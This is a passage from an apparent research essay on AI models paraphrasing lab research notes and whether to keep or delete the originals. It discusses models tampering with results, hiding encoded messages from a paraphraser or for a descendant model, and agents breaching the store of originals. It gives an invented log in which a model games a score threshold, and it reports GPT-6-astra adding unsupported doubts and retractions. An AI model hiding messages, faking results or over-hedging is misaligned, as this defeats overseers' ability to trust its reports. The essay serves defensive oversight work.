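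| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may encourage it, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They did not test this explanation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern.

Their strict standard counts a change from "did not result in" to "does not increase" as a broader claim, and they did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. Strictness suits a research archive, though, because a later session can generalize from a result like three runs out of ten but cannot recover those numbers once only the generalization is recorded.

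Several of the newer models in this comparison did worse than older ones, and the evidence on models released since then is mixed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers about the cancer papers, although they did leave things out. But in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings, and between 37.5 and 64 per cent of the paraphrases expressed more or less certainty than the original. The certainty ratings came from another model, and they matched the consensus of human raters better than the average rater's did.

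Most of the five models made claims sound more certain more often than they made them sound less certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 per cent of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite, so starting each rewrite from the original text would not prevent it.

Larger models did not reliably avoid changing the certainty of statements. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27 per cent of the radiology sentences, compared with 29 per cent for Haiku. For scientific findings, an instruction to preserve certainty made upward and downward errors about equally common, but around 40 per cent of rewrites still contained an error.

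Lowering the temperature does not fix this either. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, but Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 made changes in certainty more common. A paraphraser that always picks the most likely word is also more predictable, which could help an author find a code that survives it.

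The newest models can make the opposite mistake and add doubts that the text doesn't support. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT existed. When asked only to polish the text, none of the models added unsupported doubts. After three rounds of polishing, GPT-6-astra had retracted only 0.2 per cent of the original claims.

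When asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra retracted 7.9 per cent of the claims and softened another 38 per cent. It retracted claims about as often when the request mentioned only scientific accuracy. In one rewrite, it wrote that authorship and length "alone do not establish the degree of simplification", although the paper's readability scores had confirmed the authors' claim.

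Many of its retractions were sensible. Two doctoral students compared a set of the rewrites with the full papers. Of 18 changes that both students called retractions, they agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary. They also examined 60 added doubts, most of them by GPT-6-astra, and agreed that 36 were redundant and 16 were warranted. But the students could check the whole paper, while the model was given only a paragraph, and a paraphraser given a single note is similarly limited.

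A laboratory would therefore do better to ask its paraphraser only to reword the note, and to assess the claims separately using the logs. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because Liao and colleagues mainly measured added doubt, and polishing could still remove an author's "may".

There may also be fewer caveats to preserve. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8 per cent less frequent in machine learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. This is consistent with the models removing them, but does not prove that they did.

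### Odd wording as evidence

Wording can also give investigators clues about its author. Anwar and colleagues reproduce reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model that uses words so strangely that they cannot tell whether it is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, one commenter quotes o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient shorthand, since it repeats a word for no apparent reason. The commenter thinks it more likely that o3's style drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for writing like a person.

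Whichever explanation is right, the phrase is a clue to what happened in training, and a paraphraser would probably remove it. Here is an invented line from a research log:

> Reran seed 4. Score fine fine, the watchers illusion wants above 0.80 so above 0.80. Saved.

A paraphraser might return:

> I reran seed 4, which scored above 0.80, and saved the result.

The paraphraser kept the result and dropped the part that makes no sense, as most operators would want. But someone who read the original would probably check how the score got above 0.80.

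The value of such a clue depends on how much more often it comes from a model with something to hide. Suppose that 1 model in 100 tampers with its results, and that strange phrases appear in 20 per cent of the logs by models that tamper and 2 per cent of the logs by honest ones. A strange phrase then multiplies the odds of tampering by ten:

(1 : 99) × (20 / 2) = 10 : 99.

Finding strange phrases in the log raises the probability that the model is tampering from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, which is far from proof but enough to justify a closer look. If a paraphraser removes all the strange phrases, a tampering model's log looks like any other, and the probability stays at 1 per cent.

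These numbers are invented, and the real ratio could be much lower. Anwar and colleagues warn that hidden messages can look normal and that strange text can be a harmless by-product of training, so an investigator should not clear a model just because its notes read well.

Rewriting can also remove milder clues. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that condensing transcripts of Japanese videos tended to remove conversational expressions of doubt, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. Rewriting a research log could easily remove a remark such as "hm, weirdly high", even though it might be the first sign of a faulty measurement.

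Mistakes in reasoning are also worth keeping. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often reached correct answers to school maths problems through invalid steps, especially on harder problems. An invalid step gives readers reason to suspect that the written reasoning did not produce the answer. If a paraphraser quietly repairs the step, as GPT-3.5 did with the playing-card calculation in 2023, readers lose that clue. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* also cites an argument that written reasoning is useful for oversight because training has shaped it to help the model reach an answer, not to look a certain way. Paraphrasing makes every note look similarly tidy, whatever its author was doing.

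Investigators may also need the originals for testing, because Roger's distillation test and the comparison between informed and uninformed readers both require the original text as well as the paraphrase. Researchers may well invent better tests, but a laboratory could not run them on notes it had deleted.

### Keeping or deleting the originals

The best argument for keeping the originals under seal is that mistakes can be repaired. A laboratory that discovers its paraphraser has been turning "may be the cause" into "is the cause" can rewrite the notes from the originals. If a model turns out years later to have faked results, investigators can read what it actually wrote. Later research sessions see only the rewritten notes, so a message that the paraphraser removed won't reach them as long as the originals stay sealed.

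Someone might break the seal without meaning any harm. A developer might include the store in training data, or an agent with broad file permissions might search it for a missing setting. Investigators with 10,000 notes to read would also want help from an AI system. The most capable one available might be a descendant of the model that wrote the notes, which would make it unusually likely to understand any code hidden in them. If the original model predicted an investigation, it could even write its messages for that descendant.

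Deleting the originals closes all these routes at once. If the paraphraser has broken a code, even one that nobody has thought of, no theft, careless permission or later change of policy can then bring the messages back. The case for deletion is strongest for routine notes whose facts are all in the logs, since the original wording adds little that anyone is likely to need.

However, deleting the originals protects only against what the paraphraser removed. Any content signal that survived the rewrite is still in the version everyone reads. The laboratory also loses evidence before it knows whether it will need it. If it keeps the originals, it can still delete them later.

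Restricting access to the originals is a reasonable compromise. The laboratory could store them out of agents' reach, bar their use in training, and require two people to approve each access. If an AI system has to read them, it could work in an isolated session that returns only one of a fixed set of verdicts. If the only verdicts are "accept the rewrite" and "redo it", the session can pass on at most 1 bit per note. Over 10,000 notes this could still add up to 10,000 bits, so the laboratory should keep the verdicts away from later research sessions. A free-text report would be riskier, because the AI system could copy a hidden message into it.

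Another possibility is to keep the originals of only a random sample of notes. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 notes contain a strange phrase and that each note has a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample. The chance of missing all 50 is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8 per cent.

The sample would probably reveal that something was wrong, but the laboratory could not restore the other 95 per cent of the notes if the paraphraser had damaged them. Keeping everything for a fixed period avoids this problem until the period ends. The period is hard to choose because the evidence may become useful only after a new test appears or someone begins to suspect the author.

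Checking rewritten notes against the experiment's logs would reduce the information lost when the originals are deleted. Before deleting an original, a script could compare the run counts, scores, seeds and file names in the new version with the logs and reject any mismatch. This would catch a change from "3 runs" to "5 runs" but not from "may" to "is", because the logs do not record how sure the author was. To catch that, a model would have to compare each claim with the original before deletion. Belem and colleagues suggest a similar check that rejects rewrites with altered certainty. Neither check would preserve a strange phrase, because they cover only results and claims.

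For most research archives, the better default seems to be to seal the originals, restrict access to them tightly, and check every rewrite. If the laboratory cannot trust its access controls, for instance because its agents are capable of hacking into the store, it could move the originals to a machine with no network connection or delete some of them. Notes by the models it trusts least would be the hardest to decide about, because they are the most likely both to contain a hidden message and to be needed as evidence.
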